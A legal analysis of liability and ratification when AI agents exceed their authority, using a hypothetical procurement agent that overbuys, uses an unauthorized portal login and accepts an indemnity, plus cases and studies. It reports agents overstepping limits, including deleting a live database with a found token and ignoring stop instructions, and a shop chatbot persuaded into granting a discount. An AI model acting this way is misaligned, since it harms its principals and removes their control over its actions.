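# Who Is Responsible When a Principal Accepts an AI Agent's Unauthorized Action

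## What does it mean for an AI agent to act without authority?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for someone. A chatbot can explain how to book a flight or order stock, but an agent makes the booking or places the order. Companies and private users now give AI agents work that involves money, contracts and confidential records, and the agents sometimes do more than they were allowed to. Agency law, the rules on acting through somebody else, has long covered when one person's act counts as another's and what happens if a representative exceeds their authority. Lawyers tend to turn to these rules first when an AI agent does so, though they disagree about how well the rules fit software.

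### Principal, agent and third party

The standard US reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes the case law and which courts often follow but don't have to. Under § 1.01, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that they agree to have another person, the agent, act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Third parties are people outside the relationship who deal with the agent or whom the agent harms. Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011) gives the example of a building manager who checks and accepts a student's application for an apartment, which gives the building's owner a tenant the owner hasn't met. The owner is the principal, the manager is the agent and the student is the third party.

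The manager in that story is a legal agent, a person who has agreed to the role, whereas software has not agreed to anything. Kleinberger holds that a computer program cannot be a legal agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) applies the law's categories to software only by analogy.

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. The agent must hold that belief, and a reasonable person in its place must be able to share it. Express authority covers what the principal spelled out, and implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. In Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), for example, a driver told to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account. An assistant who goes out for a cup of coffee and charges the boss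 for a $12,000 espresso machine, an example from Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, has probably exceeded implied authority.

Under § 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Kleinberger imagines a service-station owner who promotes an employee to general manager but keeps the ordering of batteries for herself. The manager orders batteries anyway. The owner has to honor the order because station managers ordinarily order batteries and the seller has no reason to suspect a private instruction. The manager had the power to bind her but no right to do so, and he is answerable to her for the breach.

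Ratification is a principal's approval of an act after the agent has done it. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes the definition in § 4.01, under which the affirmed act has the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. Suppose an assistant told to book one hotel night books two and explains the mistake, and the boss says, "fine, keep both." The second night now counts as an authorized booking, provided the boss knew the facts that mattered.

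A principal can revoke an agent's actual authority for future acts by telling the agent, even after promising not to. Under § 3.10, the revocation normally takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, so a shop that dismisses its buyer on Friday without telling any of its wholesalers may still have to pay for what the buyer orders the following week.

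### How an AI agent gets its mandate

An AI agent's mandate, meaning what the principal has allowed it to do and within what limits, usually comes from several sources rather than a single document like a signed power of attorney. The prompt states the task in ordinary language. Settings and standing instructions carry over from one task to the next. A spending limit may be a sentence in the prompt or a cap in a payment system that declines charges above it. Credentials such as passwords and access tokens give access to particular accounts, and tool permissions determine which operations the software can call, such as reading a mailbox or placing an order.

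Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts current practice into three arrangements: users approve each action as it comes up, a model reviews actions automatically, or users write rules in advance that allow a type of action, forbid it, or make the agent ask. Even under the third arrangement, which seems closest to a proper mandate, the participants in Yan's experiment left most decisions until the agent was already at work. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote.

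A more formal version appears in *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect permissions. In some of its set-ups, each session opens with a list of granted scopes, each pairing a resource with an action (read or write). Nothing written later in the session can extend the list, including a message claiming temporary access. Even so, the model receives the list as text, with an instruction to refuse anything outside it.

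What an AI agent is authorized to do seldom matches what it can do. Conventional software sets strict limits on a user's actions, but an agent gets much of its authority through language, which is less precise, and its tools often allow more than its instructions do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent's ability to delete the files in a workspace does not amount to permission to delete them. A prompt can also explicitly forbid an action that no technical control blocks. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and continue after she told it to stop.

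When a principal's instructions limit how an AI agent may use a tool, leaving the tool switched on does very little to show that the agent may exceed those limits. Authority comes from the principal's words and conduct, and § 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, requires a reasonable reading of both in context. An employee with a key to the stockroom, for example, would not reasonably take it as permission to sell the stock. If the instructions don't address the tool's use, a lawyer could argue with some force that the principal signaled permission by leaving it on.

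### An order for 800 filters

A company tells its procurement agent to buy up to 500 filters at $20 each, for a maximum of $10,000. The agent finds the price using a supplier-portal login that nobody gave it, then buys 800 filters for $16,000. It also accepts an indemnity clause, which requires the company to cover the supplier's losses if certain claims arise. The company receives the filters on Monday.

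The company here is both the principal and the deployer, the business that put the AI agent to work. The supplier is the third party. The provider is the firm that built or supplied the agent or the model inside it.

The quantity and the total break an express limit. No reasonable reading of "up to 500" includes 800, so the agent had no actual authority for an order of that size, however good the price. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a similar example with a human assistant, who has a $100 limit for a courier but spends $150. If the extra spending is beyond the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the principal the $50 difference. The procurement agent overspent by $6,000 and has no money, so the law's ordinary remedy against an agent that exceeds its authority is unavailable, and one of the companies involved must bear the loss.

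Written limits seem to help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks in two versions that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had consented to. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped on the paired tasks when the block was included, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Qu and colleagues draw a lesson about test design, since an agent that can look up the boundary no longer has to infer it. For deployers, the result also suggests that leaving a limit unstated is risky. However, success on one set of coding tasks doesn't guarantee that a purchasing agent will respect a numerical limit in its prompt.

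The company said nothing about indemnities, so the agent had actual authority to accept the indemnity clause only if that authority was implied. In a similar illustration from the Restatement, which Kleinberger reprints, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit checks, and one check states on the back that endorsement releases all claims against the payer. The manager understands the job as banking the checks, and has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims. Open Casebook reaches the same result for a buyer of old books who signs a purchase agreement containing an arbitration clause about an unrelated dispute. An indemnity tied to the filters themselves would be more closely related to the purchase than either of these terms, and a buyer in a trade where such clauses are routine might reasonably accept one. Without evidence of that kind, an open-ended promise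 to cover someone else's losses is hard to describe as incidental to buying $10,000 of filters.

Even careful observers disagree about what an agent may do when its instructions leave gaps. In one task built by Zhang and colleagues, a performer asks an agent to send show dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sends the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer judged that the extra details went beyond the request, but the AI model that graded the runs treated them as harmless context. Instructions can also leave a gap about price. Riedl and Desai discuss a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and point out that when bird flu has pushed prices up, an implied instruction to buy at the best cost does not settle whether to pay more or go without.

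The portal login is a different kind of unauthorized action because the agent used forbidden means to do a permitted task. If the agent had used the same login to buy exactly 500 filters at $20 on plain terms, the purchase would have been within its mandate, but the access would not. The company could be pleased with the contract but appalled at how the agent got it, and the invoice would not show that the access was unauthorized.

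In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups at PocketOS, a small software company, according to *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (Ticong, 2026). The agent was doing routine development work when it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to make the deletion. The account comes from the company's founder, who offered it as a warning to other companies (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Milder cases of unauthorized action are probably far more common. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already had was enough, but it searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

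Cao and colleagues classify oversteps by the boundary the agent crosses: the data it may see, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and the time within which it may act. In their tests, taking too much data was by far the most common overstep. In the filter order, the agent crosses the scope boundary by ordering 300 extra units, and the data and tool boundaries by using the login. It doesn't cross the time boundary in the order as described, but it would if it kept buying after the job was done.

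Estimates of how often agents overstep vary widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented incidents into 286 tasks, each with a list of acts that the assignment did not cover, and ran them on four models inside three agent programs. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent committed at least one listed act. On matched tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague request or a tedious permitted route produced more overstepping than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so hostile outsiders are not the main explanation. Cao and colleagues found much higher rates, between 43% and 61% for the most capable of their 13 models, but they placed a tempting shortcut in every task and describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday frequency. For 86% of the tasks they analyzed, at least one run finished the job without overstepping, which makes it hard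 to argue that the work required it.

Cao and colleagues found that better models overstep more, while Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. Part of this apparent disagreement probably comes from the weakest models in Cao's study, which rarely overstepped because they did little. One crossed a boundary in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of them. In Zhang's study, three of the four models completed about 95%.

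Acting without authority does not require bad faith or even damage. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's reporter, observes that many human agents who exceed their authority are simply mistaken, but still breach their duty to the principal. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about software, using the example of a user who asks an agent only for suggestions on which emails to delete. The agent deletes some itself. They turn out to be promotions of no value, but the user never gave the agent authority to make that decision.

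The filter company's position on Monday is more awkward because it may want to keep the filters. Eight hundred at $20 could be a good buy, and the people unloading the boxes may know nothing of the indemnity or the login. The first question is what keeping the filters commits the company to. It might owe the price of 500 or of 800. It might also have accepted the indemnity, and it might have to answer for how the agent got into the portal. The second question is whether any of the loss shifts to someone who could have stopped the order before Monday but did not, perhaps a purchasing manager with a cancel button or an engineer at the provider.

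## Is the AI agent's act already the deployer's own act?

Suppose a company's AI procurement agent orders 800 filters. If the law treats the agent as a tool, like a pen used to sign a purchase order, the order is the company's own as soon as the software sends it, and no later approval is needed. Keeping the goods might weaken the company's position in a dispute, but the contract doesn't depend on it. If the law instead treats the agent like an employee, the company can argue that the agent had permission to buy only 500 and exceeded its authority. The supplier would then have to prove apparent authority or show that the company ratified the order afterwards.

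Ratification matters only where an act does not already bind the deployer. Attribution comes first, and means treating what a system did as the act of a particular person or company. Attribution alone doesn't determine who pays, because a company can concede that an order was its own and still have a defense, for instance that the supplier knew the quantity was a mistake.

### The statutory rules

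The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, according to law professor Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to an electronic record, without a human reviewing it. An AI agent that places orders easily fits this definition. Despite the word "agent", UETA's official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool and starts from the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

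Under § 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. According to the comment, the machine itself need not intend anything, because the necessary intention comes from its programming and use.

Under Section 9, as published by the Massachusetts Legislature in *Attribution of electronic signature; effect*, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure such as a password works. The comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agents as the person's own. In the filter case, account details and server logs would probably show that the order came from the company's system, so the company would struggle to claim that a hacker sent it.

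Hoffman takes these provisions to make every act of the agent the deployer's own. The introduction to UETA supports him, since it describes machines' actions as binding the people who use them, with or without human review. But the operative text is more limited. Section 14 provides that a contract "may be formed" and leaves its terms to ordinary contract law, and the comment to § 9 disclaims any change to existing rules of attribution. The comment's example is an order that a computer issues within particular parameters, whereas the procurement agent acted outside its parameters.

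It isn't obvious what the parameters of an AI agent are. In a conventional ordering program, the 500-unit cap would be in the code, and the program could not send an order for 800 unless the code or the data was wrong. The filter company's cap was a sentence in a prompt, which the software was able to ignore. UETA assumes programs that work only within preset limits, but it anticipates systems that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and leaves courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

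The comment to UETA § 10 suggests how the drafters would have classified the filter order. In its example, a buyer's system turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000, and the comment classifies the discrepancy as a "change" between what the buyer sent and what the seller received. It doesn't address whether the system had authority to order 1,000. Treating the discrepancy as a change rather than a question of authority seems the more natural reading of UETA as a whole. The Act contains no separate test of an electronic agent's authority, and a supplier can't see a private instruction to software any more than it can see a manager's note to a programmer.

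The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is weaker on this point than Hoffman suggests when he equates it with UETA. Under § 7001(h) in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN leaves attribution to other law, so a deployer could still argue that an action outside the agent's mandate isn't legally attributable to the deployer. This argument matters less in states that have adopted the official version of UETA, because § 7002 allows them to apply that version in place of § 7001.

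The most detailed rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 and published with a guide, UNCITRAL (2025). The Model Law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, whose output can vary even when the input doesn't, so it applies to AI agents. Under article 7, an action is attributed according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they have none, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the action, among other circumstances. That person need not have known about the individual steps the system took, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution.

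Article 7 only identifies the person behind the output. The guide leaves liability, and any claim the user may have against a provider, to other law. It also states that there is no intention to displace the law of agency, but in the narrower context of a person who uses a system on someone else's behalf, such as a purchasing manager acting for an employer.

Under Article 8, which is optional for countries that adopt the Model Law, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The filter company would have trouble meeting either condition. Zhang and colleagues' agents overstepped in about a fifth of test runs, and as such results become more widely known, it becomes harder for a deployer to call overstepping unforeseeable. More importantly, an order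 for 800 filters at the usual price looks like any other order to the supplier. Article 8 would help the company more if the agent had ordered 80,000 filters, or if the supplier had seen the 500-unit limit.

Businesses can settle this by contract without waiting for legislation, because whatever they have agreed takes priority under article 7. A buyer and supplier could agree, for example, that no automated order above a stated amount counts as the buyer's until a named employee confirms it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms for this purpose at the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute had not approved their draft as of late May.

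### Contracts made by computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst et al* (1972), an insurer blamed its computer for reinstating a lapsed car-insurance policy. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case under Kansas law. At about 12:45 one Saturday morning in October 1969, Bockhorst had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a premium to State Farm and told its local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the check but didn't mention the accident. By Monday a claims adjuster and a claims superintendent both knew about it, but the information wasn't in the company's computer. The computer reinstated the policy effective 12:01 a.m. on Saturday, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm didn't tell Bockhorst that he wasn't covered until November 18.

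State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse coverage, because a computer had reinstated the policy automatically. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court held the company to the policy.

On its own, that line would make a company responsible for anything its computer sends out, but the holding is narrower. Under Kansas law, State Farm could waive a right only if it knew the relevant facts, and the court found that its employees knew them before the notice went out. The mistake was also human, since the computer worked as intended on incomplete data. At the filter company, people supplied the right number and the software didn't use it. Murrah's premise that a computer operates only on the information and directions people give it doesn't describe that case very well. *Bockhorst* is still good authority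 against a company disclaiming a document because its computer issued it.

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, went further in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about trading software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 an oversight during a password change cut off the program that collected prices from other exchanges. Six days later, Quoine's systems automatically closed out two customers' positions by buying the cryptocurrency Ether at the best price available on its own exchange. The seller was B2C2, whose software used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether, about 250 times the going rate, when the market was empty or nearly empty. Thirteen trades went through at or just below that price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether. Quoine canceled the trades the next day.

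B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four of the five judges were in the majority. In their view, the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms, so it didn't matter that neither side knew in advance that the trades would happen or on what terms.

Quoine's main defense was that its customers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 couldn't take advantage of it. The defense depended on what B2C2 knew, but no human at B2C2 had foreseen the trade, so the court looked at the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the code until the contract was formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he set out to exploit that. The court found that he did not. It also held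 that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades.

The court tied this method to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input and can't develop responses of their own. The judges described the parties as content to abide by their algorithms at least within "the ambit of their programmed parameters". Both programs had worked as designed, but the procurement agent did not follow its instructions.

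A court could extend the *Quoine* method to an AI agent by examining what the people who set it up knew and wanted. This would help the filter company, because its prompt proves that it never wanted more than 500 filters, but it wouldn't be enough to escape the contract. The mistake defense also requires that the supplier knew of the mistake, or at least should have known and behaved unconscionably, and an order for 800 filters at $20 isn't suspicious.

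### What a chatbot tells customers

The recent rulings on AI mostly concern false statements, where the legal test is different. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and doesn't bind other courts. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts the facts. The airline's chatbot told a passenger he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. He applied in time and enclosed a death certificate, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy was different. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded damages.

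The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that what it told customers was accurate. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract to pay a refund, so the case is weaker support for enforcing an AI agent's promises than it first appears.

A German court has since given much fuller reasons. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. Someone had asked the company's chatbot whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. It then gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed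 specialist training.

Aesthetify defended itself much as the deployer of an AI agent would. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, that no human had decided to give those answers, and that an outside developer had trained it only on website content that contained no false claims about the doctors. Even assuming the chatbot was as autonomous as the company claimed, the court treated its answers as the company's own conduct under unfair-competition law. It relied on a 2021 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that generated contracts from users' answers. That software also produced individual documents without a human decision on each one, but people had chosen to put it into service.

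After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off, then had a prompt instruction and a keyword filter added, and the false answers stopped. The court reasoned that a company able to do this had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated. This reasoning is persuasive for a chatbot that nobody had instructed on the subject, but less so for the procurement agent, which broke an instruction it already had. Its deployer could say that it used the influence it had. The court's other reason, that the company chose to deploy the system, applies in both cases.

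The order forbids Aesthetify to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awards the association €260 in costs for its warning letter. The Hamm court is an appellate court, but it heard this case at first instance because German law sends consumer-protection suits of this type directly to appellate courts. It gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

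DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for what chatbots on their websites tell people. Hamm fits that trend fairly well, since a court can order a company to stop misleading consumers without finding it careless, but *Moffatt* fits poorly because the passenger won on a finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care. DLA Piper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026.

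Hinojosa argues that a chatbot's promise can already bind a company in contract through apparent authority. The company puts the chatbot on its official website, gives it a customer-service role and lets it answer in the company's name. A customer who can't see the chatbot's internal instructions may reasonably conclude that it is allowed to make the offer. If so, the company has to honor the deal, just as the service-station owner had to honor her manager's order for batteries.

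Hinojosa's own example shows a limit of this argument. In a story that a small UK business posted online in early 2026, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%. The chatbot generated a coupon code, which the checkout system rejected. The customer placed a large order anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who has spent an hour persuading a chatbot, and then seen the checkout reject the code, has good reason to doubt that the shop agreed to the discount. The bereavement fare is a much stronger case for apparent authority, because airlines offer such fares and customers ask customer service how to get them.

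Hinojosa would give disclaimers little weight, arguing that companies could otherwise use them to avoid all responsibility. This seems right for a sentence buried in the terms of use. But apparent authority depends on what the principal has led people to believe, so a clear notice beside the chat window that the assistant can't grant discounts should carry a lot of weight.

Whether a chatbot is treated as a tool or an agent affects what the customer must prove. A human agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, so if a chatbot is like an employee, its assurance that it may approve an 80% discount doesn't establish apparent authority. If it is a tool, the assurance is the company's own statement, and the customer doesn't need to show apparent authority. The company would then have to argue that no reasonable customer would have taken the offer seriously.

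### Autonomy as a defense

California has legislated against the argument that Air Canada and Aesthetify made. AB 316, enacted in 2025, covers civil suits against defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. DLA Piper explains that these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others).

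AB 316 removes a defense without creating a claim, so the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant breached some duty. The AI agent's behavior can still be relevant, because a deployer can try to show that nobody could have foreseen it. The evidence for this may look a lot like the evidence for the forbidden defense, that the agent acted autonomously. How to distinguish the two will probably be one of the first things lawyers argue about.

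The statute also fits injury claims better than contract claims. A supplier that sues for the price of 800 filters is seeking payment under an agreement, and isn't obviously claiming that an AI system harmed it. The company's defense that the agent lacked authority isn't obviously an argument about autonomy either. AB 316 would be much more relevant if the supplier sued over the agent's use of the portal login.

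Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has publicly taken a similar position. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he is chairman. It also reports him saying that AI companies had blamed a loss of human control in cases where the logs showed a system following its instructions, and that he would use the FTC's existing powers against such companies.

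Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC may approach its next case, but they have no legal force. The claim that agents always follow orders is also too broad. Brinsa points to PocketOS, where an agent broke explicit safety rules when it deleted the live database, though it used only access that was within its reach. The deployer can still be the right party to answer for the result when an agent disobeys, so Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim.

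### Tool, agent or neither?

Legal scholars disagree more about how to justify holding somebody responsible for an AI agent than about whether to do so. Many legal rules require intention, but AI systems lack minds in any ordinary sense. Gervais and Nay (2026) address this problem in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that legal intent was never simply a matter of someone's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct, impute it to corporations, and sometimes treat it as a fiction for purposes such as allocating blame or managing risk. On this view, a court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, and attribute it to a human principal, without making the software a legal person.

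This works well against a deployer who claims that nobody intended anything, but it is less helpful against one who intended something else. The filter company's recorded intention was to buy no more than 500. Gervais and Nay list several existing doctrines that could connect the agent's conduct to its principal, including agency law, electronic-agent contracting and *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The court's choice of doctrine may decide the case, because each treats overstepping differently. Under agency law, the test is whether the agent had authority. Under *respondeat superior*, it is whether the act was within the scope of employment. UETA has no equivalent of either test.

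Toomey, who teaches contracts at Iowa, has argued that the law shouldn't enforce agreements between machines at all. Toomey's article *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, as Hoffman summarizes it, challenges the standard view that a contract depends on what the parties said and did, whatever they privately meant. Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies that it's a deal. This looks like an agreement to an outside observer, so the courts should enforce it under the standard view. Toomey finds that result absurd.

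The argument has two steps. First, words need an intentional source to mean anything, and a language model has no more intention than clouds that happen to form a sentence. Second, the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, all refer to the mental states of persons. Toomey concludes that outward signs matter as evidence of what people agreed to, because courts can't trust what a party later says it meant. Two people can still agree to be bound by whatever a language model produces, but a court would then be enforcing their agreement, not the model's.

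Hoffman accepts much of the theory but doubts that it covers the disputes likely to reach court. In those disputes, companies deploy agents to deal with suppliers and customers who ship real goods. The principals have authorized the agent but not the particular transaction, so the deal is neither a pure exchange between machines nor a clear human agreement to accept the output. Hoffman gives three reasons to enforce these contracts: suppliers rely on them, litigating what each deployer really agreed to would be expensive, and excusing deployers would encourage them to use agents more aggressively and disclaim more.

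The last reason seems strongest to me, and it does not depend on Hoffman's broad reading of the statutes. If a company could keep its agent's good purchases and disown the bad ones, every supplier would be giving it a free option. Toomey's second step is also much weaker once a human supplier has shipped the filters, because that supplier has expectations to protect. It is still a useful warning about terms that no human on either side considered. If one company's software inserted the indemnity clause and another's accepted it, there may be no expectation worth protecting.

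Cheong and colleagues raise a different objection in *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. They argue that agency law assumes one agent loyal to one principal, whereas the company that trained a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user all shape what an AI agent does, so it can be unclear who the principal is. In their fictional example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent, and the software would be LitAI's instrument.

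They also think that *respondeat superior* fits badly. To decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment, courts often ask whether the employee was pursuing some personal purpose. Software seldom has one, so nearly every deviation would fall within the scope, and the business behind the software would be fully responsible. The doctrine would in effect produce the same result as treating the software as a tool.

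These problems matter between users and providers, but much less to the supplier, which has an order from the filter company's account and doesn't need to know whose system prompt influenced the quantity. UNCITRAL's fallback rule attributes the order to the company, as the person using the system for that purpose. Cheong and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that providers can make users approve an agent's actions after the fact, and so turn a harmful outcome into the user's own decision.

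Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, concludes that existing contract law is flexible enough to handle AI-formed contracts, including unexpected outputs, without a special regime. This is probably true for ordinary purchases. Tool-based reasoning and agency reasoning both protect a supplier who had no reason to suspect a problem, but not one who knew of it. They lead to different results mainly when the deployer never presented the software to the supplier as its buyer, or when the agent agrees to an unusual term.

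### What binds the filter company before it accepts anything

If the supplier accepted the order in good faith before the truck arrived, the company is probably bound to buy all 800 filters for $16,000, even if it sends them back unopened. Under UETA the order is attributable to the company, and the law of mistake offers little help if the supplier had no reason to notice a mistake. Agency law gives the same result if the company had set the software up as its buyer, for example by letting it place earlier orders, because a cap on quantity doesn't affect a supplier who doesn't know about it.

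If the supplier knew about the cap, however, the company should not have to buy the extra 300 filters under either approach. The supplier could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to buy 800, and it would also have reason to know that the order was a mistake. It may still be able to enforce the purchase of 500 if a court is willing to divide a single order.

In a middle case, the supplier knew nothing of the cap but had never dealt with the company or its software before. The company has a reasonable defense under the agency analogy, because it had done little to make the agent look authorized, but almost none if the software is treated as a tool. The statutes and the rulings on automated systems support the tool approach, so I expect the supplier to win. I'm less confident in this case because none of those rulings involved software that exceeded an express limit.

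It is more doubtful that the indemnity clause binds the company. UETA leaves the terms of an automated contract to ordinary law, and under its comments a human would be bound by conditions she had a chance to read before clicking "I agree". If the software is a tool, a clause that the portal displayed to it is probably part of the contract. By analogy with agency law, the clause binds the company only if a purchasing agent in that trade would normally have power to accept it. A routine indemnity connected with the filters could be binding on either view. An open-ended promise to cover the supplier's unrelated losses probably fails the agency test, and a supplier that showed such a clause to a purchasing bot would have trouble claiming that it thought the company had agreed. Whether the company is bound by a clause like that could well depend on what it does after Monday.

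The portal login isn't a term of the order, so the company can owe the full price whether or not the agent was allowed to use the login. Whether the access was unlawful depends on other rules, including the computer-access laws at issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over its shopping agent. UNCITRAL's article 10 and AB 316 would both prevent the company from escaping liability just by pointing out that software did it. But some of the rules on access require that a person knew the access was forbidden, and nobody at the company may have known before Monday that the agent had used the login.

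## When does accepting the result approve the unauthorized act?

Ratification matters most where attribution doesn't settle the filter dispute, as with the open-ended indemnity, or the extra 300 filters if the supplier knew about the cap. Even if neither initially binds the company, the company can take on both obligations by approving them later, perhaps without meaning to.

Sometimes approval is simple. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honored the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. Once he did, it hardly mattered whether the quotes had already bound the company. Ratification can settle doubts about what an agent's authority covered, which DeMott counts among its practical benefits. Approval is harder to determine when a company wants only part of what its agent did, or likes the result but not how the agent got it.

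### The Restatement's test

Under § 4.01, a principal ratifies an act by agreeing that it will affect the principal's legal position, or by acting in a way that reasonably implies such agreement. If the filter company's purchasing manager writes to the supplier, "We'll take the 800," that is approval in words. If the company resells 700 of the filters, a court could infer approval from conduct. Approval is harder to judge if the company stays silent or leaves the boxes unopened in a warehouse.

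In the United States, the principal needn't tell anyone outside its own organization to approve the act. An internal message such as "fine, we'll keep them" can be enough if the supplier later obtains it. French and English law have the same rule, according to DeMott, while German law requires the principal to tell either the agent or the third party, and Dutch law requires it to tell the third party. A human agent who is told will usually pass the news to the supplier, but it's unclear whether typing "okay, keep it" to software would satisfy the German rule.

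For the principal to ratify an act, the actor must also have acted, or claimed to act, as the principal's agent (§ 4.03). Under § 4.04, the principal must have existed at the time of the act and must have legal capacity when it ratifies. An established company meets these requirements. But if two founders have an AI agent sign a software subscription in their startup's name a week before they incorporate it, the startup can't ratify the subscription later and has to make its own contract instead.

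Ratification can also come too late. Under § 4.05, it has no effect once the third party has withdrawn, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding the third party to the deal would be unfair. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. The company can ratify the order if filter prices rise in the following week, or reject it and buy elsewhere if they fall. By then, the supplier may have turned other buyers away.

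Legal systems differ in how they protect the supplier. US law lets the supplier withdraw before the company ratifies, apparently even if it knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. English law doesn't, because ratification takes effect from the date of the original act and overrides the withdrawal. German law lets the supplier withdraw only if it didn't know the agent lacked authority. It also lets the supplier demand that the company say whether it ratifies, and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal.

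Under § 4.06, approval doesn't bind a principal that didn't know the material facts and didn't realize it was missing them. How much the principal must know is a large question in itself, so the examples here assume that the company knows the material facts unless otherwise noted. Under § 4.07, the principal must ratify all of a single transaction or none of it.

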